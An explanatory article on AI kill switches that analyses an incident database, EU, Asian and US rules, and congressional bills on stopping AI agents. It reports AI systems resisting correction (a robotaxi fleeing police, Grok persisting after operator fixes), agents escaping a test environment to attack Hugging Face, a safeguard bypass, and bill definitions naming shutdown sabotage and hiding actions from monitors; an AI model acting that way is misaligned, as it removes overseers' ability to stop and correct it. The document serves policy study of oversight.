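The pattern changes when the incidents are grouped by how independently the system acted. The table combines Perez's published counts with counts calculated from his percentages.

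| System | Incidents | Stopped | Stop available but unused | Authority missing | Technology missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-agentic | 883 | 155 | 190 | 467 | 71 |
| Assists a human decision | 210 | 48 | 103 | 34 | 25 |
| Agentic | 120 | 38 | 47 | 5 | 30 |

Of the 35 agentic incidents in which nobody had set up a way to stop the system, 30 lacked the technology to do so. Perez calls a system agentic if it pursues a goal over several steps with little supervision, which includes self-driving cars and patrol robots. Of those 30 incidents, 15 involved vehicles, eight involved robots and only six involved software agents, which is far too few to say what coding agents usually lack.

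Perez also labels this breakdown exploratory, because he hadn't registered it in advance. The models agreed less often on how autonomous a system was than on what stopped it.

Operators may learn more from the 47 agentic incidents in which a stop went unused than from the 35 in which no stop existed. Unused stops were more common, and those incidents resemble OpenAI's decision in June to let a test run continue after an alert. This is another reason to agree in advance who must act on an alert.

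Agentic systems were also stopped more often, in 32 per cent of incidents compared with 18 per cent for non-agentic ones. Perez can't tell whether this is because people are warier of autonomous machines or because these machines pose greater risks. He found only two cases in which a system resisted being stopped or corrected. One was a Cruise robotaxi that drove away from a police officer, and the other was the chatbot Grok, which kept inserting a political topic into unrelated answers after its operators first tried to correct it.

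### Why 80 per cent is not the risk of a session

Like the accident reports, the database leaves out sessions that went well, and probably most of those that somebody stopped in time, so none of these percentages measures the chance that an operator will fail to stop an agent.

Suppose 10,000 agent sessions go wrong and operators stop 9,000 of them before any serious harm. If one in 1,000 of the stopped sessions becomes public, the database gains nine incidents. If one in 25 of the other 1,000 becomes public, it gains 40. About 82 per cent of the recorded incidents would be sessions that operators did not stop before serious harm, even though they stopped 90 per cent of the sessions that went wrong.

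Perez's incidents are also limited as evidence about agents, because nine in ten involve systems that aren't agentic. Many concern deepfakes, defamation or biased decisions, and half date from 2024 or earlier, before coding agents with terminal access were common.

A survey of organisations could come closer to the answer if it asked how many agents each organisation runs, who can stop each one, when somebody last tested the stop and how long it took. The WanAware survey measured only confidence. Readers would also need to know who paid for any such survey, whom it covered and how it worded the questions.

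An organisation can ask itself the same questions. In IT Brew, Brian Trzupek of the security company DigiCert advises listing every agent and dividing them into small groups that existing cloud controls can manage. The web shop would list three agents: the one repairing the test, the one reviewing its changes and the one answering customers. If the developer can't say who would stop the customer-service agent at night, she has found a gap without waiting for an incident.

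### What the EU requires

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires the makers of high-risk AI systems to build in a stop button or something similar, so that the person overseeing the system can interrupt it. The system must then "come to a halt in a safe state".

Whether a system is high-risk depends mainly on its use. The category includes systems used for hiring, credit scoring and operating critical infrastructure, and those that serve as safety parts of some products. An agent that ranks job applicants would probably be high-risk, while one that repairs a web shop's tests normally would not, however much access it has.

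The organisation using a high-risk system must also suspend it in some circumstances. But Perez points out that no public authority may press the stop button. Authorities can instead order a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a risky system. The European Commission has a similar power over general-purpose models, such as those used in coding agents. A company that disobeys the Commission faces a fine of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

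Perez counts enacted laws even if they don't yet apply, and the EU has postponed its requirements for high-risk systems. Companies therefore need to check the current start date for their kind of system.

### What 40 sets of rules leave open

Besides the EU law, six of the 40 instruments contain a binding requirement to stop something: two Korean acts, two Chinese measures, Vietnam's AI law and California's AI Transparency Act. The other 33, including the policies of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft, either don't mention stopping or only recommend it.

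Only three laws provide for stopping a running system. Most of the binding rules stop a service or one use of it. California's act, for example, requires a company to revoke a customer's licence within 96 hours if the customer has disabled the labelling of AI-generated content, but the system keeps running for everyone else.

| Law | Who may or must act | When |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The person overseeing the system; the organisation using it | Mostly at their own judgement |
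| Korea, Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization | The head of any central government agency may require a shutdown | To prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies; the recipient may refuse with good cause |
| Vietnam, Law on Artificial Intelligence | Developers and providers must act; authorities may require a temporary suspension | After a serious incident |

The rules barely address who decides to stop an agent when several companies are involved. Perez lists six places where someone could halt an agentic system: the model, its connections to tools, the server that runs the agent's program, the servers that run the model, the chips and the power supply. A cloud company may control one of these and the model's maker another. None of the 40 instruments provides for stopping an agent in several places at once, which a good technical stop has to do.

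None of the binding rules specifies what an operator must save before stopping an agent, such as the machine's memory or the local transcript. The closest is a 2026 Chinese rule for services that imitate human conversation, which requires providers to keep the relevant records when they limit or stop such a service because of a major security threat.

No instrument in the review fully specifies when a stopped AI system may resume operation. The October 2026 guidance from NIST and other US agencies covers restarts after an incident, but it is voluntary.

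Without such rules, Anthropic and the US government had to work out the conditions for restarting two models in June 2026 while customers waited. The government had issued an export-control order barring foreign nationals from the models, because someone had shown a way around their safeguards. Anthropic disputed that the problem justified the order. It couldn't separate its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. Access returned in stages, and the public model was available worldwide again on 1 July, after Anthropic had trained a filter against the demonstrated method.

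### The kill switch bills in Congress

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill in the US House of Representatives, would create the first power in the United States to order a halt to a running AI system.

| Provision | What the bill proposes |
|---|---|
| Companies covered | Those that offer others access to an AI system developed with more than $100 million worth of computing power, and that earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year |
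| Duty to be able to stop | Halt the model's output, end users' access, suspend particular accounts or kinds of use, and shut the system down |
| Reporting | Within 15 days of learning of a covered incident |
| Emergency order | The Secretary of Homeland Security may order proportionate action after a covered incident |
| Duties after an order | Preserve the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and telemetry, notify users where practicable, and confirm compliance |
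| Appeal | A request to reconsider within 48 hours, which doesn't suspend the order; a petition to a federal court within 60 days |
| Penalties | Up to $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions |

Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) describes the power as covering systems that can cause catastrophic harm. Under the bill's text, however, the Secretary must first determine that a covered incident has occurred. These incidents include unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or causes $100 million in damage. They also include sabotaging a shutdown instruction, hiding actions from a monitor, or pursuing a goal that the developer or operator didn't intend.

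That last kind of incident has no minimum level of damage, so the number of reportable incidents depends heavily on how officials interpret "goal". If a company's model runs a million agent sessions a day and one in 100,000 meets the definition, the company would have to report ten incidents a day.

The bill also excludes what happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing", and it defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, but only after escaping the environment meant to contain them. A company and the government could disagree about whether the exclusion covers such a case.

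Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the bill as H.R. 9917 on 23 July. By early October it was with a House subcommittee, and Moran was still its only cosponsor. If Congress doesn't pass it before the current term ends in January 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, tried on 16 September to pass his AI Emergency Button Act by unanimous consent, a fast procedure that a single senator can block. Rand Paul of Kentucky blocked the attempt, according to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). The bill would require advanced models sold in the United States to have a kill switch and would leave its use to the companies. The Senate could still consider the bill through its usual process.

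The Stop Rogue AI Act, a less prominent proposal, might affect ordinary operators more. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that two House members announced the bill on 9 September but had not yet formally introduced it. It would have NIST write guidelines on how organisations should track their agents, verify who built them and monitor what they do.

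### California's order

On 18 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to study a kill switch requirement, but the order doesn't yet require one (CBS News, *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation*). Two agencies had until 16 November to recommend changes to state law, and their advice could lead to a special session of the legislature (Jefferson Public Radio, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026). The state also announced the experts chosen to help (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order*, 2026).

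The order also requires recommendations on outside safety evaluators and on extending incident reporting to losses of control like the July break-ins. California already requires large developers to report critical safety incidents, but Jefferson Public Radio describes the threshold as high.

Newsom had vetoed a kill switch requirement two years earlier. That bill would have required developers to be able to shut down a model, its training and every modified version they controlled, and to consider whether a shutdown might disrupt critical infrastructure.

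### Should the law require a switch?

Supporters argue that AI systems now take actions as well as answer questions, so their makers must be able to stop them. A legal duty would make companies build that ability before an emergency and let someone outside the company order a stop if the company hesitates, perhaps for fear of losing customers. OpenAI took a long time to stop its September run, which shows that a capable company with good intentions can still act late.

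The sponsor's copy of the House's AI Kill Switch Act is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the break-in and eight days before OpenAI admitted its role. Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026) nonetheless reports concerns that the bill is a "knee-jerk reaction to a single incident".

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours limited government, makes a better objection in the same article. He doubts that officials could use such a law quickly enough to stop an intrusion, and he fears a "false baseline of safety", in which companies meet the legal minimum and do no more. There is some support for his objection in the bill's text, which doesn't require companies to hold stop drills.

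Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that under the House bill, each company would keep control of its own systems and carry out orders itself. Others object that no single switch could control all AI. Jason Rebholz of Evoke Security told IT Brew that using one would be like trying to shut down the internet globally. He is right about a universal switch, but the bill doesn't propose one.

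His point still shows a limit of the bill. A company that has published a model's weights can stop the copies on its own servers but not those other people have downloaded. Stopping an agent that runs on a downloaded copy is up to whoever operates it.

Paul worried that a broad requirement could cover search engines and software that doctors use to check prescriptions. The House bill's cost and revenue thresholds would exclude most software makers from its duties, but a prescription program that relies on a covered model would stop working if the government ordered that model shut down. The bill requires officials to consider disruption to critical infrastructure and a switch to backup systems, but many smaller businesses would have to arrange their own backups.

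The web shop would be one of them. A shutdown order to its model provider could interrupt the agent mid-task, so the developer would still need her own kill switch and tested backups.
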